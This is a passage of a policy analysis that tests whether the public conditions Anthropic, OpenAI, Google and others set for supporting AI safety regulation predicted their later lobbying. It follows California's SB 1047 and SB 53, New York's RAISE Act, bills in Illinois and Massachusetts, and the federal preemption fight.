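The first argument against Anthropic's conditions is that some harm is irreversible. A fine or a lawsuit cannot undo mass casualties, and liability alone may not deter a developer enough, since the damages might exceed what it could pay. Under Anthropic's July proposal, a developer could publish a weak plan, follow it faithfully and face no penalty until a catastrophe happened or was imminent. Anthropic noted that people sceptical of catastrophic risk could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril, but the public would be in danger too.

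In legislative hearings, Wiener gave a related reason for compulsory rules. A company might behave responsibly now, he said, but nobody knew who would run it in five years or what profit pressures it would face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, told CalMatters in the story LAist republished that a company under pressure should not be trusted to follow its own procedures.

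The whistleblower request is also hard to reconcile with a concern for safety. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees complained that existing law protected people who reported illegal activity, but many AI risks were not yet illegal. Legislators then expanded the bill's protections to cover reports of dangerous models even if no one had broken the law. Anthropic wanted to limit the protections to reports of false statements and breaches of a company's own safety plan, which would have left a worker unprotected if the plan was honest but inadequate. Anthropic argued that the broader wording could encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets.

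Anthropic's request to extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days has a similar weakness. Anthropic said the shorter deadline would distract people responding to an incident. But the incidents included the theft of a model, and 15 days is a long time for the state not to know about that.

Anthropic's best defence is that it asked for developers to bear more liability for misuse of their models, while most opponents wanted them to bear less. Y Combinator and its start-ups had argued that responsibility should lie with people who misuse a model, not with its developer. Anthropic answered that a laptop maker can't prevent a terrorist from misusing a laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse, so developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. A company that only wanted to disable the bill would have had little reason to add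 that argument.

It also asked that developers publish their safety plans, whereas the July bill had developers file them with the Division. The final bill required publication, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets. This let outsiders compare plans, and the Attorney General could request the unredacted versions.

Self-interest could explain part of this. Anthropic already had a safety plan and described itself as a pioneer of such policies, so a law built around them would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without a plan. The liability clause could also help a developer in court, because a good plan would count as evidence of reasonable care. But the same clause would have exposed Anthropic to liability if its plan turned out worse than those of comparable companies.

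Anthropic also hoped that a narrower bill would win over other opponents, but this largely failed. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing", according to SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*.

The July list would have seriously weakened the state's ability to act early, while keeping a real duty to plan and adding to the consequences of planning badly. It would have undermined the bill's main purpose if that was to let the state prevent disasters, but mostly preserved it if that was to make developers answerable for their own precautions. Anthropic moved towards supporting earlier government intervention in its 2026 framework, which suggests that its objection in 2024 was at least partly about timing.

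### OpenAI's appeal to Congress

OpenAI (2024) marked its letter to Wiener "oppose". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, above all the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI safely. But he proposed no amendments, and argued instead that AI's effects on national security and competitiveness "require" federal regulation of frontier models.

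Kwon argued for federal control partly on practical grounds. Preventing the misuse of AI to build biological or nuclear weapons takes specialist knowledge, which is mostly found in federal security and science agencies. If states competed for the few available experts, both state and federal governments might have too few. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

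Silicon Republic reported that Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and had acknowledged the core provisions to be "reasonable and implementable". The first claim is nearly right. Kwon criticised the safety protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General, and the Board of Frontier Models, but only because a state would be in charge of them. He did not object to anything the bill required developers to do.

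Wiener's second claim is overstated. Kwon never described the provisions as reasonable or implementable, and supporting the intent behind "some" of them is a much weaker statement. The letter shows that OpenAI chose not to dispute the bill's requirements, not that it accepted them.

No amendment could have met this venue condition. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* makes a similar point, that OpenAI gave one specific criticism and did not say it would support the bill if lawmakers addressed that criticism.

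OpenAI gave examples of federal action it supported, including three bills in Congress. One would give the US AI Safety Institute legislative backing, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would improve AI education. As Kwon described them, none would require a frontier developer to do anything. He also cited President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others had made to the White House. These measures may have been worthwhile, but none was a federal equivalent of SB 1047.

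The bill included some form of everything Altman had asked the Senate for in May 2023 except the licensing agency. It targeted future models, as his proposed licences did.

OpenAI therefore opposed a bill that was in some ways milder than its chief executive's own proposal. The company could say that it had always meant federal rules, since Altman was addressing Congress. But anyone who used his proposals to predict OpenAI's position would have expected at least partial support for SB 1047, so the case is uncertain.

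OpenAI did not discuss the risk that Congress would do nothing if regulation were left to it. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted that it would. On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally, but that it was concerned Congress would not act in time. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years.

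Besides sending the letter, OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill, as did Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg. Some former OpenAI employees lobbied for the bill. In a *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and legislative leaders on 22 August, they warned that AI companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping to make biological weapons.

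Kwon's letter is a clearer forecast of OpenAI's later lobbying than Altman's testimony. It implies that OpenAI would oppose other state bills on frontier models but be open to state laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, which Kwon said states could handle. However, the condition had changed by August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) was asking California to bring its rules into line with national standards.

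### Google, Meta and the other companies

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that it would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta feared that the bill would hold developers responsible for whatever other people did with their models.

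Meta's objection had a real basis, because the bill covered some harms caused by modified copies of a model. Legislators could have partly addressed it with a broader exemption, since the July text already excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the original had not materially contributed to them. Google's general complaint about the business climate is much harder to address with an amendment. But an exemption might not have satisfied Meta either, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all argued, according to ABC News, that safety rules should come from the federal government.

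Elon Musk and his company xAI backed the bill in late August, according to Astral Codex Ten. Musk's adviser on AI safety, Dan Hendrycks, ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Musk's support shows that a frontier developer could accept the bill without the further amendments Anthropic wanted. Three of the largest developers were trying to stop SB 1047, which counts against some opponents' claim that it was a scheme by large AI companies to burden smaller rivals.

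The main trade associations opposed the bill before and after the amendments. In June the Assembly committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. On 23 August a coalition led by the California Chamber urged legislators to vote no. According to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition supported "safe and secure innovation" and a national approach, but "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047.

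That sentence matters more than the specific complaints that follow it. The coalition objected to customer checks, vague definitions, and liability for harms caused by third parties, all of which legislators could have changed. But the coalition had declared that no redrafting would be enough, so it left them no conditions to meet. One complaint was also out of date, because the coalition quoted a clause about customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model, while the July text and the final bill both say "train".

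The table summarises each organisation's position when the bill passed. The last column shows whether California's legislators could have won the organisation's support, or at least ended its opposition, by amending the bill.

| Organisation | Position | Could an amendment have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No formal position, leaning in favour | Yes; it had promised support if lawmakers made all its changes |
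| OpenAI | Opposed | No; it wanted federal rules |
| Google | Opposed | Undetermined; it also preferred federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed | Partly, on open-source models; it also preferred federal rules |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral, with a preference for national law | Undetermined |
| xAI | In favour | Not needed |
| Coalition led by the California Chamber | Opposed | No, by its own account |

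Microsoft's entry is based on what its lobbyist told Lovely. LAist also mentions a long letter from Microsoft to lawmakers, and a coder who read it might change the entry. The label "opposed" for Google and Meta covers both "oppose" and "oppose unless amended".

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how it selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them, and ignored whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

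Astral Codex Ten called the first objection insincere, arguing that nobody else held it. That isn't quite true, because the California Chamber's coalition had also argued in its floor alert that cheaper models could cause critical harms "unchecked". But the coalition was not asking legislators to extend the bill to those models, and many opponents feared that the bill would reach small developers. Newsom was right that training cost is an imperfect measure of danger, but a threshold that misses some dangerous models is a stronger reason to expand a law than to have none.

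Newsom's veto endorsed neither Anthropic's argument nor OpenAI's. He did not mention most of Anthropic's remaining concerns, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He gave OpenAI the result it wanted but disagreed with its reason. He replied "I disagree" to those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

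The lobbying's effect on Newsom's decision is hard to establish. Astral Codex Ten suggests that he was repaying wealthy supporters such as the investor Ron Conway, but it offers no direct evidence that Conway or anyone else changed his mind. Newsom's message left open the possibility of regulation in California. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to design a new framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

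## State laws of 2025 and 2026: did the stated conditions hold when new bills met them?

California's legislature tried again to regulate frontier AI in 2025, and lawmakers in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts also took up frontier AI bills. By then the large developers had said a good deal about what regulation they would accept. For each bill, this section compares the company's latest statement with its letters, testimony and endorsements to see whether the statement correctly predicted its position.

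### California's SB 53

Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 described fairly precisely the kind of law it would support, one that held developers to safety plans they had written themselves. SB 53 came close to this. It also gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Anthropic had asked for the same 15-day period in 2024. The company endorsed SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law.

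An observer could have predicted Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 from the letter. But the bill was not a demanding test, because Anthropic already had a safety framework and the law added fairly little to what the company was doing.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's earlier statements suggested that it would oppose SB 53 whatever the bill contained. In August 2024, it argued that frontier models needed federal regulation. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and the industry and complained of "overly burdensome state laws".

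In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to PYMNTS. He did not mention SB 53 by name or ask the state to leave AI regulation to Congress. His proposal would have let OpenAI meet California's requirements without doing anything more, because the company had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate its models.

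Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that need classified knowledge, which a state can't. But SB 53 required developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks. It did not require California to test models. The EU's Code requires publication only where necessary. A company can also sign a code without following it, and OpenAI could have left its voluntary agreement with CAISI at any time. The exemption would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI.

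Legislators could have met Lehane's condition by adding a clause, and California's final law meets a small part of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the state acts, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, explains that California lets developers comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The EU's Code wouldn't qualify because it isn't federal, and a voluntary testing agreement probably wouldn't count as an equivalent standard.

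Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed over his work on the bill, said the company had worked consistently to weaken it, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Lehane later told Politico that OpenAI's effort to shape state laws had already succeeded in California, which suggests the company was content with the result but not that it had supported the bill. The August letter is the firmest evidence from before the bill passed, so the entry for OpenAI should be "sought an exemption". OpenAI reported over $300,000 of lobbying in California for the 2025–26 session, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, but that total doesn't help decide the entry because it covers every bill OpenAI worked on.

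Meta, which had opposed SB 1047 and preferred federal rules, called SB 53 a step in the right direction that still left room for improvement. It said so only after the legislature had passed the bill, when Meta gave up nothing by supporting it. The comment shows that Meta could accept a state law, but not what its lobbyists had asked for while the bill could still be amended.

### New York's RAISE Act

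In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that it banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm. The bill also applied to companies based on their spending on computing instead of their revenue, which would have covered well-funded start-ups with little income and some Chinese developers. An earlier version also required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement because of industry opposition.

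Trade associations led the public campaign against the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the AI Alliance opposed it, as did Tech:NYC, a New York group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One campaign group spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The bill's sponsors later complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The entries for Google, Meta and Microsoft still need evidence of what each company did itself.

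Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace the whole bill with the wording of SB 53, with minimal changes. Legislators resisted and won back several provisions before Hochul signed the act on 19 December. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, even if they only have reason to believe that one has occurred. Their safety plans must explain in detail how they handle each risk, and a new state office oversees AI. But the signed act omitted the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on computing costs.

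The industry's tone became more favorable as the act's text changed. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support for the act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

OpenAI's August letter had asked California to align its rules with those elsewhere, so it was reasonable to expect the same request in New York. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the RAISE Act largely by pressing Hochul to match California's law. Lehane agreed that OpenAI had been particularly successful in working through the two governors, whom he called "incredibly important", though he didn't describe this as weakening the act. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment.

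The prediction was right about the kind of amendment OpenAI would want, but it could not have identified which law would serve as the model. In August 2025, OpenAI wanted California to accept European and federal arrangements in place of the state's own rules. By December, the model for New York was the Californian law that OpenAI had tried to avoid four months earlier. OpenAI did not insist on identical laws, since it supported New York's final act even though the act's reporting deadline was much shorter than California's. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) called the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

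Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act also changed as the bill changed. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the bill while the state was considering the stricter version. His criticism was consistent with Anthropic's view at the time that governments should require transparency and avoid rigid standards. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked Hochul to remove the ban on unsafe releases, but it welcomed an act without the ban. Six months later, it proposed a framework under which governments could block or deter the release of dangerous models.

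### Illinois: the liability shield and the audit

Illinois had two competing bills in the spring of 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability if their models contributed to a catastrophe. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that this protection covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It applied even if a model helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

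The legal scholars Munis interviewed thought this was a very bad trade. Anat Lior of Drexel University explained that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. But SB 3444 would have required victims to prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a weak requirement, which the bill had no means of enforcing.

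Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". This opposition was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 letter, which had asked California to make developers share the liability if a flaw in their safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic supported the other bill, SB 3261, which required published safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused certain kinds of harm to children.

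OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with what it had said. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified for SB 3444 and argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Quartz. But the bill contained a shield that California and New York did not have, so it would have made state laws less consistent. A company mainly concerned with uniformity would have asked legislators to remove it, but OpenAI did not object to the shield, which worked in its favour.

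In mid-May OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer obtained and reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and could lead to harmonised standards. She added that OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

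There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. The shield was the most important part of SB 3444, since nothing in the bill enforced the safety plans. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", which suggests the company had some role in the bill, though it doesn't establish who wrote the shield. In April an OpenAI spokesperson had said "we support approaches like this" and expressed no reservations. The reversal came after strong criticism, including from inside the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that employees had expressed disappointment about the bill in the preceding weeks.

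Besides disowning the shield, OpenAI publicly endorsed SB 315 (formerly SB 3261) before the vote, and a spokesperson promised that the company would do all it could to get the bill enacted. OpenAI had supported SB 3444 in April and withdrawn that support in May. The spokesperson described getting legislation right as an iterative process, which is a vague explanation for a complete change of sides in about a month. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of SB 315's final text doesn't mention liability for harm to children, so OpenAI may have endorsed a narrower bill than the one Anthropic had backed.

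SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit. Starting in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, an outside auditor must check whether each large developer has complied with the act, including by following its own safety framework. A developer can comply through an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires audits that are at least as rigorous.

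The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously in late May. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that trade groups had opposed it, including the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. On 26 June, legislators sent the bill to Governor JB Pritzker, who had promised to sign it. A Davis Wright Tremaine headline announced the law's enactment, but the article itself said the governor had yet to act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October that Illinois had enacted it.

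Calvin told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to press for a copy of the Californian and New York laws, "without audits". That forecast was consistent with what OpenAI had said about patchworks of state laws, but it was wrong. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for audits by independent experts, and his request would have been a better guide to OpenAI's position. However, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 despite that request, although the bill also required audits.

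The endorsement probably required little sacrifice. Transformer took OpenAI's and Anthropic's support as a sign that neither expected compliance to be onerous, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law needs. OpenAI still gave something up, because it could have supported the bill's other provisions and opposed the audit.

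### "Reverse federalism" and what it predicts

Days after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Lehane told Politico that the company wanted several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice, which he calls "reverse federalism". His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as too favorable to the industry, especially because they don't let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to win public confidence.

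He also explained why OpenAI had stopped telling states to wait for Congress. In California, New York and Illinois, he said, the question was what kind of regulations there would be, not "whether regulations were going to happen or not." OpenAI therefore had a reason to support a moderate state law even if it would have preferred none, because the likely alternative was a stricter one.

If OpenAI follows this strategy, it should support a bill that contains little beyond the safety frameworks, incident reports and audits on Lehane's July list. If a bill adds a duty that no other state has imposed, OpenAI should ask legislators to remove it and oppose the bill if they refuse. This prediction is firmer when the duty is outside testing of models, because Lehane warned against "highly technical reviews" by states.

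Critics object that the strategy turns the first state law to pass into an upper limit for all the others. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said his negotiations had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was. OpenAI answers that inconsistent laws confuse consumers, are hard for regulators to enforce, and use up money that developers could spend on safety. This argument is reasonable against laws that conflict but weaker against a law that only asks for more, because a developer that meets the strictest state's requirements will usually satisfy the others too.

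OpenAI has put resources into the plan. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported in September that the company had hired several more people to work on state policy, including former policy staff from Amazon and Meta.

### The Massachusetts test

The Massachusetts Senate approved a $575 million economic development package with AI rules attached on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules go further than any existing state law and well beyond S. 2630, an earlier Massachusetts proposal that would only have made developers disclose whether they used outside auditors.

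Press reports, such as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, describe evaluations every four months. A six-month interval also appears in the text, but for a different duty. The amendment that added these requirements, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), has three timetables:

- At least every 180 days, a large developer must publish an updated report on the catastrophic risks of its models. This includes models it uses only internally, if they are materially more capable than anything it has released.
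- At least every 120 days, outside evaluators must assess those risks for themselves. They get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and must say whether they disagree with its risk report.
- Once a year, an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the rest of the law, much as in Illinois.

The evaluators would publish their findings with some redactions. Ryan (2026) explained in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state couldn't use the findings to stop a company from developing AI.

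Reverse federalism clearly predicts that OpenAI would object to the evaluations, since they are technical reviews of models and no other state required them. The timing also makes this a good test, because Lehane published his essay on 15 July and the amendment is dated 23 July. He may have expected a similar proposal, though, as safety advocates had been discussing compulsory evaluations since at least May.

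OpenAI did object. In August, its policy executives wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers that they should consider a requirement like Illinois's annual audit, and warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Legislators could largely satisfy OpenAI by keeping the audit and deleting the evaluation, which is in a separate subsection.

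Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that Illinois's audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart every few months. His comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because a car inspector applies the state's standards, while the Illinois auditor largely checks whether a company has followed its own. A developer that faithfully followed an inadequate framework could pass that audit, but the Massachusetts evaluators would have a chance to notice the problem.

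OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers feared. The amendment doesn't require a developer to finish an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from the staff time and computing that evaluators used. Three or more evaluations a year could use enough of both to matter, but that is a much smaller problem than a compulsory wait.

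OpenAI was still willing to accept an annual audit, so its letters don't quite contradict Altman's 2023 request for independent audits. But Altman had also proposed that models pass safety tests before release, and OpenAI was now resisting outside evaluations that could take place after release. As with SB 1047, OpenAI could reply that Altman had made his proposals to Congress, not to a state legislature.

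Google also opposed the Massachusetts rules, PYMNTS reported. In its June white paper, Google had said it wanted audit reports kept confidential and no audits of the models themselves until a regulator had adopted benchmarks. Massachusetts would publish the evaluations and start them as early as January 2027, whether or not anyone had agreed on benchmarks. Google's opposition was therefore predictable from the white paper, but PYMNTS doesn't give Google's reasons, which may have included other objections.

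Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Its support was predictable, because the bill required evaluations with published results, much as Anthropic had proposed in its framework the month before. Anthropic had also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, but it supported the bill without that power.

Representative Cusack filed *Amendment #166 to H5562* in the Massachusetts House under the same title as SB 53, so it may be an example of a bill that merely copies existing law. There is no record of OpenAI's position on the amendment, and the House passed its own package on 8 July without any rules for frontier models. The Massachusetts evidence therefore supports the prediction about stricter bills but leaves the one about copies untested.

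Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the conference committee's six negotiators have had the package since 30 July and on 3 December were still deadlocked over which version to adopt. If the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, the bill dies.

### How long does a statement stay informative?

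Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards supporting stricter state rules between 2024 and 2026. The table shows how old each statement was when a bill tested it.

| Company and earlier statement | Later conduct | Approximate gap | Did the statement predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2024: developers should publish and follow their own plans | Endorsed SB 53 | 14 months | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2024: developers should share liability for catastrophes | Opposed SB 3444 | 21 months | Yes |
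| Anthropic, July 2025: rigid government standards would be counterproductive | Backed compulsory evaluations in Massachusetts | 12 months | Doubtful |
| Anthropic, June 2026: outside evaluators should publish reviews | Backed the same bill | 1 month | Yes |
| OpenAI, March 2025: state laws are a burden | Sought an exemption from California's rules | 5 months | Mostly |
| OpenAI, August 2025: state rules should match others | Sought to align the RAISE Act with SB 53 | 4 months | Yes |
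| OpenAI, August 2025: state rules should match others | Backed SB 3444, with a shield no other state had | 8 months | No |
| OpenAI, April 2026: avoid a patchwork | Endorsed SB 315, with an audit no other state required | 1 month | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026: states should copy one another | Asked Massachusetts to follow Illinois | 1 month | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2026: states should copy one another | Endorsed new kinds of rules in California | 2 months | No |
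| Google, June 2026: audits should be confidential and cover procedures first | Opposed the Massachusetts rules | Under 3 months | Yes |

Some statements stayed reliable much longer than others. Anthropic's position on liability still predicted its conduct after 21 months, while OpenAI's complaint about patchworks stopped predicting its conduct within about a month. Anthropic's statement was about the content of the law, and its reasons did not depend on what other governments were doing. OpenAI's statements were mostly about how a state's rules should relate to rules elsewhere, which kept changing. With so few cases, most of them from two companies, the difference could also be between Anthropic and OpenAI rather than between kinds of condition.

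Anthropic's statements about timing held up less well. In 2024 it argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and in 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. A sincere timing condition should lead to this kind of change, although Anthropic had never said what evidence would change its mind. The change is also smaller than it looks in Massachusetts, where the Senate's text requires developers to hire evaluators but leaves the methods to them, avoiding the rigid testing standards Anthropic had warned about. Anthropic departed much more clearly from its 2024 letter when it accepted a government power to block releases, because the letter would have limited such early intervention to a few circumstances.

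Anthropic moved towards stricter rules, so this is not a case of endorsing regulation and then fighting it. Still, someone who relied on the 2024 letter to predict Anthropic's position in 2026 would have expected too little support, just as someone who relied on Altman's 2023 testimony in 2024 would have expected too much from OpenAI.

OpenAI's reversals are closer together in time and harder to explain by new evidence about AI. In September 2026 it endorsed several more California bills, including AB 1864, on AI-assisted biological threats. Forkast attributes the change to the Hugging Face break-in, which probably did make it harder to argue against regulation. But the break-in can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was still asking Massachusetts to drop its evaluations afterward, in August. Lehane's own account, that states were going to regulate anyway, fits more of the record.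 It also implies that OpenAI's support for state laws could weaken if Congress came close to overriding them.

The meaning of a uniformity condition changes whenever a state passes a stricter law. Before May 2026, an audit requirement would have counted as a departure from the common standard. By July, Illinois had approved one and Lehane had added audits to his list of elements that every state should copy. If Massachusetts enacts its proposed evaluations, OpenAI will have to decide whether they belong on that list.

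## Testing the call for federal rules: preemption, comment letters and election spending

When a company supports AI regulation on the condition that it be federal, its requests to Congress and the president are a good test of that position, because it can no longer object that the wrong government is acting.

### What a company might want from Congress

A company that says "regulate federally, not state by state" could go on to do any of these:

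- Work for a binding federal law, which puts duties on frontier developers and penalises those that break them. Such a law may or may not override state laws.
- Work for preemption together with a light federal law, so that weaker federal duties replace the state ones.
- Work for preemption alone, so that state duties disappear and developers face no compulsory federal duties in exchange.

Asking for preemption alone contradicts a call for federal regulation, because it would reduce state regulation without adding any at the federal level. Asking for preemption with a light federal law is harder to judge, because the coder has to compare the duties the federal bill would add with the state duties it would remove. For example, a federal law that only made developers publish safety frameworks would replace most of California's SB 53, but it would require less than Illinois's SB 315 if it also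 removed the outside audit in SB 315.

Another test is whether a company would still support a federal bill if Congress kept the bill's duties but deleted the clause preempting state laws. A company that wanted federal rules because federal agencies have the expertise, as OpenAI argued in 2024, should still support most of the bill. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws would lose interest. This test isn't conclusive, because a company could sincerely want federal rules and still object to complying with both federal and state ones.

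### The comments of March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's comment is especially useful because the company was now addressing the federal government, seven months after telling California that frontier models required federal regulation.

According to Meyer (2025) in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, OpenAI wanted the government to preempt state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership, but didn't ask for binding rules. The partnership would give companies "a single, efficient 'front door'" to federal experts on security and economic competition, possibly through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Those that joined would also get an easier route to government contracts, including national security work.

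Lehane mainly argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws. He had some reason to worry about the number of bills. According to Meyer, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had counted 741 state AI bills pending that month, and several overlapped. But most bills never become law, and having many state bills is a reason for common rules rather than voluntary ones.

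This comment should be coded as "preemption alone". OpenAI could reply that the Action Plan was a policy statement, so the administration could not have used it to impose duties on developers. But the administration could not have used it to override state laws either, since that would generally take an act of Congress. OpenAI still asked for preemption, and did not ask for duties on developers.

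In its comment, Google also asked the administration to support preempting state laws on frontier models, under a national framework focused on security and innovation. Google did not specify what duties the framework would impose, so the best entry is "preemption with a light law", marked as tentative. Anthropic focused its comment on government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI laboratories, and did not ask for preemption.

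### The moratorium

Congress took up preemption in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate considered a narrower version that would have used federal funding to pressure states. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, concluded that either version would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that preemption might soon return "in a new guise", because the administration's Action Plan had endorsed a more limited version.

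The moratorium put no duties on frontier developers, so supporting it counts as working for preemption alone. Supporters argued that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* also argued for a pause, on the grounds that AI crosses state lines, that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and that states should police harmful uses within their own markets instead of governing a national one. Having the power to regulate AI does not mean Congress would use it. States passing their own laws was one of the main pressures on Congress to act, and a ten-year pause would have removed it.

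In a June 2025 article for The New York Times, Amodei opposed the moratorium as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard, which he said could then supersede state laws. This was a weaker condition for preemption than the one Anthropic set a year later.

The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Because this comes from a press report, the entries for those companies should read "reported support". OpenAI's position on the moratorium itself should be coded as unknown, although its March comment asked for much the same result.

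Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, explained that they would struggle because this bill, unlike the budget bill that had included the moratorium, could not pass the Senate by a simple majority. Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so they would have to offer something in return. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, but the need for Democratic votes gave companies a practical reason to support some federal duties, even if they mainly wanted to be rid of state ones.

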